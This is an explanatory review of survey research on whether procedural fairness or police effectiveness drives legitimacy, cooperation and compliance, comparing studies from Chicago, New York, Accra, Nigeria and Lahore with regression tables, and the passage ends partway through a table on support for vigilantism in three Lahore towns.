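# Whether legitimacy or results drive compliance across countries, and what language models learn from it

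## Two explanations of why people obey and help the police

Police and courts depend on the public for most of what they achieve. Officers cannot watch everyone, so most people who obey the law do so unobserved, and the police cannot control crime well unless residents report it and give evidence. Criminologists, psychologists and political scientists have long asked why people obey laws they could break with little risk, and why some go out of their way to help the police. Their answers mostly fall into two groups.

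The instrumental explanation is that people respond to results, risks and benefits. A driver keeps to the speed limit because she expects a fine if she does not, and a shopkeeper reports a theft because he thinks the police will catch the thief. Economists' models of rational choice and criminologists' theories of deterrence are instrumental explanations. The normative explanation is that people comply and cooperate because they think it is right. They think so because they see the authority as fair and as having a proper claim on them. A government that accepts the instrumental explanation will spend on patrols, arrests and heavier penalties. One that accepts the normative explanation will also care how an officer speaks to a driver at the roadside, which officers control far more directly than the crime rate.

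Researchers test the two accounts with surveys that measure procedural fairness and police effectiveness. Procedural fairness, often called "procedural justice", is how fairly an authority makes decisions and treats people. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides it into fair decision-making, which gives people a voice and applies rules neutrally, and fair treatment, which shows respect and trustworthy motives. A typical question is how often the police treat people with dignity and respect. Police effectiveness is how well people think the police prevent crime, catch offenders and respond to calls. A typical question is how quickly officers come when someone in the neighbourhood calls for help.

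Legitimacy needs more care, because the word has two uses. Political philosophers ask whether an institution meets some standard of justice, such as independent courts or respect for due process. Social scientists ask whether the people who live under the institution believe that it has a right to its power and to their obedience. Jackson (2018), in *Norms, Normativity and the Legitimacy of Justice Institutions*, a review of the international research, keeps the two apart, and only the second is at issue here: a police force with a bad record can have plenty of legitimacy in this sense if the public believes in it. Jackson and many others measure the belief in two parts. Obligation to obey is the felt duty to follow police orders, and interviewers ask whether people should accept police decisions even when they think them wrong. Normative alignment is the sense that the police share one's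 morals, and the matching question is whether officers usually act in line with the respondent's own ideas of right and wrong. (Tankebe and colleagues prefer a four-part definition that makes effectiveness an ingredient of legitimacy, where others treat it as a possible cause.)

The two accounts try to explain cooperation and compliance, which researchers usually measure by asking people questions rather than observing their conduct. Cooperation is voluntary help, and surveys ask how likely people would be to give it, for instance by calling the police about a crime in their neighbourhood. Compliance is obeying the law or an order, and researchers mostly ask people how often they keep rules, such as those on parking, litter, noise or speeding.

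### Tyler's Chicago panel

The normative account became influential mainly through the American psychologist Tom Tyler and his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In the spring of 1984 he interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, for about 25 minutes each, about their views of the police and courts and how far they obeyed the law. A year later he interviewed a random 804 of them again. Researchers can't ethically arrange for people to have bad encounters with the police, but a survey that interviews the same people more than once, called a panel, lets them compare someone's views before and after an encounter that happened anyway.

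*Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a review of Tyler's book, sets out his argument in three steps. Personal morality and legitimacy dominate people's decisions to comply. Legitimacy depends mainly on whether the authorities follow fair procedures. People judge those procedures largely by things other than the outcome, such as the chance to speak. Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* reports that morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy and then by people's estimates of the risk of punishment, which still had an effect. Tyler's book concentrates on legitimacy because authorities can change it more readily than they can change people's morals.

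The evidence for the third link came from residents who had recently dealt with the law in person. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, an article of 1988, analysed 652 of them: 47 per cent had called the police for help, 31 per cent had been through a police stop and 23 per cent had gone to court. Seven considerations each contributed separately to the judgement that the authorities had acted fairly:

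- whether they were trying to be fair
- whether they were honest
- whether they kept to ethical standards
- whether they let people put their case
- whether their decisions were good ones
- whether there was a way to correct mistakes
- whether they showed bias

How much each one mattered depended on the kind of encounter and hardly at all on the kind of person. Tyler's best illustration came from Chicago's traffic courts. Judges there commonly dismissed the case of any driver who appeared in person, reasoning that the trip was punishment enough, so the drivers left with no fine and no record. Tyler found that they were angry anyway, because they had come with evidence and wanted someone to hear it.

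This is hard to reconcile with a purely instrumental view of people, but it concerns satisfaction with a court, not whether people later obey the law. Hamilton's warning about explaining obedience applies to nearly every study since. Tyler's causal models "are theories, not facts", since each is one way to explain a pattern of correlations and other models may fit the same data equally well. Hamilton thought the panel was the book's great strength but also the part most in need of replication, because only 291 people in the second wave had had a substantial encounter with the police or courts.

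### How to read the coefficients

Almost all the later evidence consists of standardised regression coefficients. A regression estimates how an outcome differs between people who differ on one predictor but are alike on the others in the model. Standardising measures every variable in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of respondents from the average. If the coefficient of fairness on legitimacy is 0.5, someone who rates police fairness one standard deviation above average tends to rate legitimacy half a standard deviation above average, other things equal. A coefficient of zero means no relation. The common scale lets researchers compare fairness with effectiveness even though the questions and answer scales differ.

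The difficulty is that one predictor may work through another. If fair treatment raises legitimacy, and legitimacy raises willingness to report crimes, then legitimacy mediates the effect of fairness on cooperation. A researcher multiplies the coefficients along this path to get the indirect effect, then adds any remaining direct effect to get the total.

In an invented example for one country, fairness has a coefficient of 0.5 on legitimacy, and legitimacy has a coefficient of 0.4 on cooperation. Fairness also has a direct effect of 0.1 on cooperation. Police effectiveness has a smaller effect than fairness on legitimacy (0.2) but a larger direct effect on cooperation (0.25).

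| Invented data | Effect on legitimacy | Effect on cooperation through legitimacy | Direct effect on cooperation | Total effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Police effectiveness | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In this country, fairness is by far the main source of legitimacy, but effectiveness has a slightly stronger influence on cooperation. Two researchers could publish these findings from the same interviews under opposite-sounding titles, and both would be right. A third might regress cooperation on fairness, effectiveness and legitimacy together, get coefficients of 0.10 for fairness and 0.25 for effectiveness, and wrongly conclude that fairness hardly matters. The 0.10 leaves out the two-thirds of fairness's effect that comes through legitimacy.

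This arithmetic assumes that cause and effect run in the direction the arrows show. If people who already believe in the police tend to see any given officer as fair, part of the 0.5 reflects the effect of that belief on perceived fairness, and the multiplication overstates what better treatment would achieve.

### The New York surveys

Jason Sunshine and Tom Tyler published the second founding study in 2003. It tested the two accounts directly against each other, and it was the one researchers in other countries tended to copy. In spring and summer 2001 Sunshine and Tyler mailed questionnaires to a random sample of registered voters in New York City. Only 22 per cent came back, and after adjusting for ethnicity, income and education they worked with 483 respondents. In summer 2002 they drew on 1,653 telephone interviews, with a response rate of 64 per cent, and analysed the 1,422 respondents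 who were white, African American or Hispanic.

They compare legitimacy with three instrumental judgements: the risk of being caught and punished, how well the police fight crime, and distributive fairness, meaning whether the police distribute their services and treatment evenly across people and neighbourhoods. The table gives the statistically significant coefficients, except those for demographic characteristics. The percentage is the share of the variation between respondents that the whole regression explains.

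| Outcome | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | procedural fairness 0.62, performance 0.20, distributive fairness 0.11 (73%) | procedural fairness 0.35, distributive fairness 0.21, better neighbourhood conditions 0.07 (33%) |
| Cooperation | legitimacy 0.30, performance 0.11 (14%) | legitimacy 0.26, risk 0.16 (16%) |
| Compliance | legitimacy 0.22, risk 0.18 (9%) | legitimacy 0.14, risk 0.06 (8%) |

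Willingness to give the police wide discretion also followed legitimacy most closely (0.40 and 0.35). The ranking stayed the same after the attack on the World Trade Center, which happened between the two surveys and might have shifted New Yorkers' attention from fairness to results. It also held in each of the three ethnic groups in 2002, although African Americans saw the police as less legitimate than whites did. Sunshine and Tyler concluded that people's reactions to the police are not primarily instrumental.

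The top row deserves some scepticism, because 73 per cent is a suspiciously large share of the differences in an attitude for a regression to explain. The wording of the questions probably accounts for part of it. In 2001 the legitimacy scale had 19 items, including whether the police protect people's basic rights and whether they are honest. The fairness scale included whether they respect people's rights and give honest explanations. People who agree with one will tend to agree with the other, and Jackson warns that this kind of overlap inflates correlations across the literature. The 2002 questionnaire differed, and the fairness coefficient fell to 0.35, which is still the largest in its row. How well such scales work in different countries is a larger problem.

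Neither explanation accounts for much of the variation in compliance. Tyler cites a finding that perceived risk of punishment explains about 5 per cent of the variation in Americans' drug use, and takes this as a sign that deterrence has little effect. By that standard legitimacy has little effect either, since in New York all the predictors together, including age, sex and income, explained at most 9 per cent of the variation in compliance. Poor measurement may be part of the reason, because nearly everyone claimed to obey nearly every rule, which left little variation to explain.

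Sunshine and Tyler also fitted a model of the whole chain, and its published paths for 2001 allow the same calculation as in the invented example. Fairness had a coefficient of 0.74 on legitimacy, legitimacy had 0.28 on cooperation, and fairness had no direct effect, so its total effect on cooperation is 0.74 × 0.28, or 0.21. Performance had a direct effect on cooperation of 0.16 and a coefficient of 0.15 on legitimacy, so its total effect is 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.28, or 0.20, almost the same as that of fairness. For compliance, the total effect of fairness is 0.74 × 0.25, or about 0.19, while the perceived risk of punishment had a direct effect of 0.23. These totals come without margins of error, and with 483 respondents a gap of 0.04 is too small to rely on. But they do not show that fairness had a larger effect than results in New York in 2001, except on legitimacy.

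The study did show that legitimacy predicts cooperation and compliance more strongly than performance and risk do when all of them are in one regression. The literature often confuses this comparison with the one between fairness and effectiveness. Whether fairness or effectiveness matters more depends on whether the outcome is legitimacy, cooperation or compliance, and on whether the researcher counts indirect effects. A criminologist outside the United States who finds that effectiveness predicts cooperation at least as well as fairness does may have a result quite close to the American baseline.

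There are also non-statistical reasons to expect the answers to differ. Compliance mostly means holding back, and a sense of duty is an obvious motive for that. Reporting a burglary or giving evidence takes effort that nobody has ordered, and Jackson doubts that a duty to obey would do much to motivate it. The studies he reviews tend to support him: where researchers separate the two parts of legitimacy, normative alignment usually predicts cooperation better than obligation to obey does. A study that measures legitimacy by obligation alone may therefore find a weak link with cooperation because of that measure, rather than because of the country.

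Each New York survey covers a single point in time. Sunshine and Tyler accept that obeying the law may lead people to think well of the police, rather than the other way around, and say experiments are needed to establish which comes first. The surveys also measured what residents believed about police conduct, not the conduct itself.

In 1991, Hamilton agreed with Tyler that normative motives are important, but suspected that his model might hold only in politically and economically stable modern democracies. As evidence, she cited Tyler's own observation that revolutionary leaders tend to talk about who gets what and seldom about procedure. She wrote that fair procedures may keep citizens patient with a government for a while, but that the freedom to complain about a potato shortage may no longer do so once the shortage is severe enough.

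## Ghana: where police effectiveness predicted cooperation

Ghana is a good place to test Hamilton's suspicion. Britain ruled it as the Gold Coast, the military governed it for long periods after independence, and multiparty democracy returned only in 1993. The criminologist Justice Tankebe asked the New York questions in Accra, the capital, and reported the results in *Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana* (2009). People's willingness to help the police depended on utilitarian considerations, such as how well they thought the police were currently fighting crime. Sunshine and Tyler's legitimacy scale, the best predictor of cooperation in New York, was not a valid measure in Accra.

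### The Accra survey

Tankebe's companion article on support for vigilantism, *Self-Help, Policing, and Procedural Justice* (2009), describes fieldwork from the summer of 2006. He chose seven census areas to represent 1,724 and drew sixty households from the records of each, which makes 420, though he gives the total as 450. In each household he listed the adults alphabetically and picked one at random. Of the 450 questionnaires, 374 came back, a response rate of 83 per cent, far higher than for the mailed survey in New York.

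The sample has weaknesses. Tankebe left some questionnaires with people and collected them later, so someone else in the household may have filled them in. He thinks this is why the sample had too many men and too few people with little schooling, and he reweighted the answers to correct the balance of men and women. The answers also came from only seven areas. Neighbours tend to know the same officers, so we learn less from these 374 answers than we would from 374 spread across the city.

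Fifty-three per cent of respondents said they had been victims of crime in the previous twelve months, compared with 23 per cent in the British Crime Survey at the time. The respondents in Ghana therefore had strong reason to care whether the police could catch thieves.

The studies of cooperation and vigilantism probably use the same interviews, judging by their dates and design. Both draw on surveys of Accra residents, and Tankebe's *Police Effectiveness and Police Trustworthiness in Ghana* (2008) uses the same kind of sample, 450 households from census areas. Tankebe had finished a doctorate on the legitimacy of the Ghanaian police in 2007, and he is unlikely to have run a separate survey for each article. If the articles do share interviews, they can't confirm one another, because any quirk of the sample would affect them all.

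### Obedience without trust

Sunshine and Tyler's legitimacy score combined trust in the police with the felt obligation to obey them. Combining the two makes sense only if people with more of one tend to have more of the other. In Accra, Tankebe found no statistically significant relationship between them, so the combined score meant little. Someone who thought officers dishonest but always did what they said could get the same score as someone who trusted them and would argue with an order.

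Tankebe concluded that researchers need to ask why people consent. People may agree that they should accept police decisions they think are wrong out of a sense of duty, or because they have learned that arguing with an officer leads to a beating. Tankebe attributes the second response to "dull compulsion", in which people obey because they think they are powerless to change how the police behave and have stopped expecting anything else. The sociologist Eamonn Carrabine had made a similar argument about prisoners. A survey in a country with abusive police could therefore find plenty of "obligation" that a researcher could mistake for legitimacy.

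The failure of the legitimacy scale in Ghana is a measurement problem, separate from the finding about effectiveness. A bad scale can't predict cooperation well, so other predictors will look better beside it. But even in New York, police performance had about as large a total effect on cooperation as fairness did, once indirect effects are included. The scale's failure is therefore the clearer departure from the American results.

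People in Accra may still have cared about fairness. In the 2008 article, Tankebe found that people who thought the police were effective also trusted them more, and that perceived fairness accounted for much of this link. People who saw the police as effective tended to see them as fair, and those who saw them as fair tended to trust them. He warned that even a police force that cut crime might not win much trust if it went on treating people badly. People may also have one overall opinion of the police that shapes their answers about effectiveness, fairness and trust.

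### Tankebe's historical explanation

*Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana* argues that results matter so much for cooperation because the police lack legitimacy and the public feels alienated from them. It traces both problems to the force's colonial origins and its poor performance today. On this reading, someone who feels no loyalty to the police may still call them, but only if the call seems likely to help.

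*Imperial policing and the antinomies of power in early colonial Ghana* (2020) describes how, from 1870 to 1900, British officials in the Gold Coast bought enslaved men from the north and the Niger hinterland, freed them and conscripted them as constables. The officials called these men Hausas and considered them a "martial race", while local people knew them as a group with an enslaved past. In *Self-Help, Policing, and Procedural Justice*, Tankebe adds that colonial police helped extract crops and minerals at gunpoint, which did not require them to be fair or to answer to the public. Governments after independence made few serious efforts to change the force. Police brutality was common under military rule, and many Ghanaians hoped that the return to democracy would improve matters, but Tankebe thinks it largely failed to.

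*In Search of Moral Recognition?* (2013), also by Tankebe, explains the influence of the past somewhat differently. Colonial administrators judged their police by whether they controlled crime and kept order, and the Ghanaian police still base their claim to authority on these results. Public anxiety about violent crime therefore threatens that claim, and the police have responded with dramatic shows of force, including the extrajudicial killing of suspected robbers. On this account, people may care about results partly because the police have offered results as the reason to support them.

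Both accounts are plausible, but the survey data aren't enough to confirm either or choose between them. Everyone in Accra lives with the same colonial past, so researchers can't measure its effect by comparing residents. The answers also fit poorly with the part of the explanation that blames poor performance, because respondents seem to have thought worse of the police's honesty and manners than of their competence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating in the vigilantism article was 3.35 for police effectiveness, but only 2.55 for trustworthiness and 2.57 for how the police treat people. The effectiveness score includes how safe people feel in their own neighbourhood, which may have raised it.

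Other former colonies offer a better test, and the results differ. Tammy Rinehart Kochel and colleagues studied Trinidad and Tobago, which Britain also ruled. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, people there who saw the police as legitimate and fair were more likely to report crime, while seeing the police as highly effective seemed to make no significant difference on its own. Colonial policing alone evidently does not produce the Accra result.

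### Testing dull compulsion in Nigeria

Tankebe proposed dull compulsion as an explanation but did not measure it. Akinlabi and Murphy (2018), in *Dull Compulsion or Perceived Legitimacy?*, wrote survey questions to measure it and tried them in south-west Nigeria. Like Ghana, Nigeria is a former British colony whose police have a reputation for extortion and violence. They approached people at churches, mosques and colleges in six state capitals and analysed 600 questionnaires. This was a convenience sample in which 89 per cent had been to university, and they warn against generalising from it to Nigeria as a whole.

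Respondents rated four statements about dull compulsion from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- It is better to obey the police than argue with them.
- The police often treat people who argue with them harshly.
- Arguing with an officer amounts to signing one's own death warrant.
- The police will get tough with anyone who doesn't cooperate.

The average was 3.76, compared with 2.14 for police legitimacy, which covered both obligation and shared values. These Nigerians thought it wise to obey the police but did not think they owed them obedience. People who saw the police as corrupt or predatory agreed more strongly with the four statements (coefficients of 0.34 and 0.17).

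Akinlabi and Murphy then used dull compulsion and legitimacy to predict compliance with the law. Neither had any effect (both coefficients were −0.02). Perceived fairness had no effect on legitimacy (0.00), and effectiveness had a small one (0.12). All the predictors together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in legitimacy.

One of their minor results bears directly on Tankebe's worry that surveys mistake dull compulsion for legitimacy. If they do, people who feel compelled to obey should also score higher on the legitimacy questions. In Nigeria the correlation between the two was 0.008, practically zero, even though three of the five legitimacy questions were about obeying or accepting police decisions. Respondents seem to have distinguished a duty to obey from compulsion. This is the most direct evidence available on the point, and it goes against Tankebe, but it does not settle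 what people meant in Accra, where the questions and the sample were different.

The main result is harder to interpret. To measure compliance, respondents were asked whether they had bought stolen goods, used banned drugs such as marijuana, driven while drunk or forged a document. Agreeing with these statements means admitting to an offence, but Akinlabi and Murphy treat a high score as more compliance and do not mention reversing the answers. The average was 2.09. If they reversed the answers, the typical respondent, recruited at a place of worship or a college, admitted to all four kinds of offence. It is much more likely that most people denied them and that a high score means more lawbreaking.

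The direction of the scale matters because the strongest predictor of the score was having suffered abuse by the police (0.36). Akinlabi and Murphy infer that abuse frightens people into obeying the law. If a high score instead means lawbreaking, people who break the law more also report more abuse, perhaps because they meet the police more often. Effectiveness (0.26) and fairness (0.24) would then go with more lawbreaking too, which is odd, so both readings are awkward. The two coefficients of −0.02 are close to zero whichever way the scale runs.

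Even so, the null result for dull compulsion shows less than it seems to, because the idea concerns how people behave when they face an officer. A driver who pays a bribe at a checkpoint because he sees no way out has no particular reason to refuse stolen goods the next day, when no officer is present. Akinlabi came to a different conclusion about cooperation, reporting in his later book, *Police-Citizen Relations in Nigeria*, that it depends less on legitimacy than on effectiveness and dull compulsion.

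### Support for vigilantism in Accra

Crowds in Ghanaian cities sometimes catch a suspected thief and beat or kill him. Criminologists usually attribute vigilantism to absent or incompetent police. If they are right, police effectiveness should matter at least as much for vigilantism as it does for cooperation. Tankebe was sceptical, because vigilante violence in Ghana clusters in Accra, Kumasi and Tema, where the state is strongest and about a fifth of the country's police are stationed.

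*Self-Help, Policing, and Procedural Justice* measured support for vigilantism with five statements, including that it is all right for members of the public to beat up crime suspects and that nobody should blame people who kill armed robbers. It then added groups of predictors to a regression one at a time. A negative coefficient in the table means less support for vigilantism.

| Step | Predictors added | Significant among those added |
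|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age, sex, education, political affiliation, victimisation, contact with the police | Education −0.20, age 0.15 |
| 2 | Police effectiveness, experience of police corruption, rating of the police leadership's efforts against corruption | Efforts against corruption −0.16 |
| 3 | Quality of treatment, quality of decisions, distributive fairness | Quality of treatment −0.18 |
| 4 | Police trustworthiness | Trustworthiness −0.40 |

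Once the model included trustworthiness, neither the treatment people expected nor efforts against corruption had a significant effect of their own. Tankebe takes this to mean that they matter because they build or destroy trust. Effectiveness was not significant at any step. Older and less educated people remained more supportive, though the effect of age appeared only in the reweighted data. The final model explained 20 per cent of the variation. Young people carry out most of the violence, and Tankebe suggests that their elders' approval may encourage them in a society that respects age.

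The coefficient of −0.40 is probably too large. One of the five statements was that it is pointless to hand a suspect to the police because they won't bring him to justice. That is as much a complaint about the police as an endorsement of vigilantism, so people who distrust the police will naturally agree with it. This flaw also makes the result for effectiveness more convincing. People who rate the police as ineffective should tend to agree with the statement too, but even with it included, Tankebe found no significant link between ratings of effectiveness and the score.

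So in one city, and probably in one set of interviews, effectiveness predicted willingness to help the police and trustworthiness predicted opposition to vigilantism. The two outcomes ask different things of people. Someone who calls the police wants a service and will sensibly consider whether they can provide it. Someone who approves of a mob denies that the police alone have the right to punish, which is much closer to what researchers mean by legitimacy. (Researchers in Pakistan later asked about vigilantism too.)

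In later surveys in Ghana, the results also depend on the outcome measured. Tankebe, Boakye and Amagnya (2020) studied commercial drivers, who deal with the police far more than most people do. Drivers who thought the police were fair were more likely to say they would cooperate, but there was no evidence that fairness by itself affected how often they broke traffic laws. Drivers who had experienced police corruption, or knew others who had, reported more violations. In a survey of 530 young adults, legitimacy had no effect on willingness to report corrupt transactions to the police, according to *Cooperation With the Police Against Corruption*.

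Fairness did predict cooperation among drivers in Ghana, which qualifies the 2009 finding. Tankebe has also changed his definition of legitimacy since then. Tankebe, Reisig and Wang tested his four-part version on university students in Ghana and the United States and found it was related to cooperation. That version counts effectiveness as part of legitimacy, so a researcher who uses it could describe the Accra result as evidence that legitimacy does matter, and the disagreement would then be partly about how to define legitimacy.

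### Ghanaians and the American police

In *Procedural Justice, Obligation to Obey, and Cooperation with Police*, Pryce, Johnson and Maguire (2017) surveyed Ghanaian immigrants in the United States. Those who saw the police as fair felt more obliged to obey them and were more willing to cooperate. Perceived effectiveness had no influence on obligation but was the strongest predictor of cooperation. Respondents' views of the police in Ghana influenced neither. Because these immigrants were raised in Ghana but now deal with a different police force, the results suggest that the conduct of the Ghanaian police isn't the whole explanation for why effectiveness predicts cooperation in Ghana.

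The results for obligation resemble Tyler's and the results for cooperation resemble Tankebe's, although the same people answered both sets of questions about the same police. This suggests that the outcome being measured explains much of the difference. If Ghanaians simply cared more than Americans do about police effectiveness, it should have influenced their sense of obligation too. The history of the Ghanaian police can't directly explain how immigrants respond to officers in America, though they may have formed habits of mind in Ghana that they no longer connect with the police there.

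The finding about the home police is fragile. Daniel Pryce's doctoral dissertation, *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and Cooperation With Police* (2014), also studied Ghanaian immigrants, using 304 questionnaires and two focus groups. It found that effectiveness was the main influence on both legitimacy and cooperation, and that views of the police in Ghana did affect views of the American police. The later article probably uses the same questionnaires. One difference is that the article looks at obligation to obey, while the dissertation looks at legitimacy more broadly and concludes that the common ways of measuring it may not suit these respondents. If that is why the results changed, whether effectiveness contributes to legitimacy depends on how the researcher measures legitimacy.

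Pryce (2018), in *Ghanaian immigrants' differential trust in and obligation to obey the US police*, went back to focus groups in Virginia and could not clearly establish whether participants deferred to American officers from a sense of duty or from dull compulsion. Immigrants may have reasons to avoid trouble with the police that are unrelated to how legitimate the police seem.

A sample of 304 is weak evidence about which predictor is stronger. Each standardised coefficient has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 or more in either direction, and the dissertation concluded only that instrumental concerns "may be slightly more important" than normative ones. That difference could easily reverse in another sample. The respondents also can't stand in for the residents of Accra, because moving to America takes money, education or family connections. And because the survey covered only Ghanaians,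 it can't show whether they put results first because they are Ghanaian, because they are immigrants or because of how their local police behave. Separating these explanations would require asking their American-born neighbours the same questions about the same officers.

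## Pakistan: fairness, results and corruption in Lahore

Pakistan's police, like Ghana's, first served British rule, and after independence in 1947 they served whoever held power. Jackson, Asif and colleagues (2014), in *Corruption and police legitimacy in Lahore, Pakistan*, cite surveys by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International in which Pakistanis named the police as the country's most corrupt public body every year from 2002 to 2010. In the 2011 survey, 54 per cent of those who had recently dealt with the police had felt compelled to pay a bribe, compared with 15 per cent for the health department. People who feel compelled to bribe the police might well want protection and honesty from them before they care about a respectful hearing.

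Fairness still mattered in Lahore, the capital of Punjab province. People who thought the police were fair trusted them more and felt more obliged to obey them. People who thought the police were effective also trusted them more, and trust was more strongly linked to effectiveness than to fairness. The survey did not cover cooperation or compliance, so it offers evidence about the sources of legitimacy but not its effects.

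### The survey

Jackson and colleagues picked two of Lahore's nine towns at random, Gulberg and Ravi, then smaller areas and households within them. They drew 450 households and completed 404 interviews, a response rate of 90 per cent. Interviewers spoke to whichever adult was available, so this is a random sample of households but not quite of adults, and 78 per cent of respondents were men.

Two questions measured experience of corruption. Respondents said whether they had ever paid an officer, or promised a favour, to overlook their own unlawful behaviour, such as speeding, assault or theft, and whether they had seen someone else do it. Only 12 per cent had never done so and only 11 per cent had never seen it, while a quarter had done so "many times".

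The fairness questions covered respect, dignity, people's rights and whether officers explain their actions. The effectiveness questions covered catching criminals, answering calls, controlling violent crime and helping people when they need it. To measure legitimacy, Jackson and colleagues used three statements about obligation to obey and three about general trust in the police, such as "The Lahore police are trustworthy". They assume that trust reflects normative alignment, though they accept that asking directly about shared values might be better.

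Only 3 per cent of respondents agreed that the police treat everyone with respect, and 3 per cent that they respond promptly to calls about crime. Tankebe worries that researchers can mistake fear for a sense of duty in survey answers. Pakistanis often fear the police too, but about nine in ten respondents rejected each of the statements about a duty to obey them.

Trust and obligation again proved to be different things. A statistical model that merged them into one legitimacy score, as Sunshine and Tyler had done in New York, fitted the answers badly. A model that kept them apart fitted well. (On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the scores were 0.79 and 0.94.)

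### What predicted legitimacy

The table gives the standardised coefficients. Jackson and colleagues say only that the effect of effectiveness on obligation is not significant, but the indirect effect they publish implies a coefficient of about 0.14.

| | Trust in the police | Obligation to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Police effectiveness | 0.63 | about 0.14 (not significant) |
| Procedural fairness | 0.34 | 0.21 |
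| Experience of corruption, direct effect | not significant | not significant |
| Corruption, by way of effectiveness | −0.28 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Corruption, by way of fairness | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Share of variation explained | 77% | 11% |

The first column shows nearly the reverse of New York in 2001, where fairness was by far the stronger predictor of legitimacy. The second column is closer to the American pattern, since fairness is the only significant predictor of obligation. But the gap between 0.21 and 0.14 is too small to mean much with 404 respondents. Fairness seems to have predicted obligation weakly, and effectiveness may have too.

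People with more experience of corruption rated the police as less effective (−0.44) and less fair (−0.35), and people who gave lower ratings trusted the police less. These two indirect effects of corruption on trust add up to −0.40, which is substantial. But when Jackson and colleagues held ratings of effectiveness and fairness constant, people who had paid bribes many times trusted the police no less than people who never had.

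The 77 per cent warrants the same caution as the 73 per cent in New York. One of the three trust statements, that the police try to find the best solution for people's problems, is close to one of the effectiveness statements, that the police are always able to provide the assistance the public need. This overlap probably inflates the 0.63. The trust statement is also hard to classify, and Asif and Tankebe counted it as a measure of fairness in a later article on Lahore. Moving one of the three statements from legitimacy to fairness could change both coefficients noticeably.

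The abstract says that legitimacy may rest on fairness and also on the police's "demonstrated ability to control crime and avoid corruption". The tables support this if "also" means in addition to fairness and "legitimacy" mostly means trust. Later summaries tend to be stronger. Jackson wrote in his 2018 review that concerns about effectiveness and corruption may, in some places, crowd out judgements about fair process. If that means fairness stops mattering, it did not happen in Lahore, where fairness still had a coefficient of 0.34 on trust in a model that also included effectiveness and corruption. Policing Insight's *Global progressive policing* cites the study as evidence about corruption and ineffectiveness, which makes it sound as though fairness did not matter.

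### The threshold explanation

To explain why effectiveness counts for so much more in Lahore than in New York, Jackson and colleagues take up Tankebe's suggestion that the police in Ghana had yet to reach a "minimum threshold of police effectiveness". In the United States, Britain and Australia, they argue, most people assume that the police are of some use, and when crime rises they ask for more police and seldom turn to someone else for protection. Because nearly everyone there shares this assumption, it does little to explain why some people see the police as more legitimate than others do, and fairness can matter more. In Lahore people doubt that the police are any use, so they judge them on that. Jackson and colleagues add that a police force must also be minimally honest before fair procedure can have its full effect.

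The idea is plausible and makes testable predictions. Legitimacy should rise steeply with effectiveness and only gently with fairness among people who think the police fail at the basics, and the pattern should reverse among people who think the basics are in place. If a city's police improved a great deal, fairness should become a stronger predictor of legitimacy there.

The Lahore survey can't test any of this, because almost everyone in it thought the police were failing and hardly anyone was above the threshold. The model also gave fairness the same coefficient for all respondents. If there is a threshold, that coefficient should depend on how effective people think the police are, but Jackson and colleagues didn't add a term for this. They offer the threshold as a possible explanation for the difference between Lahore and the richer countries, but Lahore differs from those countries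 in many other ways.

The explanation would be weaker if effectiveness added nothing in a place where people think the police are useless. Trinidad and Tobago may be such a place, since effectiveness alone seemed to make no difference to reporting there. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance summary, this was true even of victims, who have most reason to want protection. But that finding concerns reporting, not legitimacy, and the summary does not say how low people's ratings of the police were. The explanation would also be weaker if effectiveness still dominated where the police are competent. The findings on Ghanaian immigrants in the United States lean that way, since effectiveness was the strongest predictor of their cooperation with American police. The result for obligation in Lahore is also awkward for the explanation. People there were far below any reasonable threshold,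 so they should have tied their duty to obey more closely to results than to fairness, but they tied it at least as closely to fairness.

The larger weakness is that nobody has said where the threshold is. If researchers decide that a country is below it because effectiveness has a large coefficient there, no result could count against the explanation. They would have to set the threshold in advance using another measure, such as how many reported burglaries the police solve. They would also have to measure police competence separately from danger, since a competent force can work in a dangerous city. *What price fairness when security is at stake?* (Bradford, Huq and colleagues, 2014) examines danger in South Africa.

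A rival explanation predicts a similar pattern. *Why do people cooperate with the police and criminal courts?* (2025), a comparison of thirty countries, found that fairness was consistently the strongest predictor of legitimacy, and was especially important where people widely see the police as fair and inclusive. In that account, fairness matters more where people expect it from the police and regard them as representing a group they belong to. Countries with fair police probably tend to have effective police too, so separating the two explanations would require countries whose police are fair or effective but not both.

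### Support for vigilantism in three towns

In November 2008, residents of a Karachi neighbourhood caught three men they suspected of robbery, beat them, poured petrol on them and set them alight. Press reports said the residents blamed the police for being corrupt and ineffective. Tankebe and Asif, in *Police Legitimacy and Support for Vigilante Violence in Pakistan*, tested whether people with these complaints are more likely to support such attacks. They put four of the five statements from the Accra survey to people in Lahore.

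The researchers say they chose three of Lahore's nine towns at random: Gulberg, which is wealthy; Ravi, where many residents are migrants from the countryside; and Wagah, on the border with India. Interviewers approached the head of each household and completed 516 of the 576 interviews they attempted. The sample was 74 per cent male.

The earlier survey, which Asif co-wrote, also covered Gulberg and Ravi and used some of the same questions. A new random draw of three towns would include both only one time in twelve, so the two articles may share interviews. The age counts don't quite fit that explanation, because the earlier sample had about 109 people aged 18 to 25 and the later one, though larger, had only about 99. Still, it is safest not to treat the second survey as independent confirmation of the first.

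Support for vigilantism was high. Forty-nine per cent agreed that it is all right to beat up crime suspects, 61 per cent that nobody should blame people who kill armed robbers, and 75 per cent that it is pointless to hand a suspect to the police. Town of residence alone accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the support score.

Tankebe and Asif used five questions about bribery and favouritism to measure what they call lawfulness. A higher score means the respondent has encountered less corruption, so a negative coefficient means that people who had encountered less of it were less inclined to support vigilantism. They split fairness into the quality of police decisions and the quality of treatment, and effectiveness into how safe the neighbourhood is and how well the police respond when people need them. An asterisk marks a statistically significant coefficient.

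| | Wagah | Ravi | Gulberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the regression | 119 | 239 | 149 |
| Average support for vigilantism (1 to 5) | 3.23 | 4.02 | 3.20 |
| Lawfulness | −0.19* | −0.15* | −0.28** |
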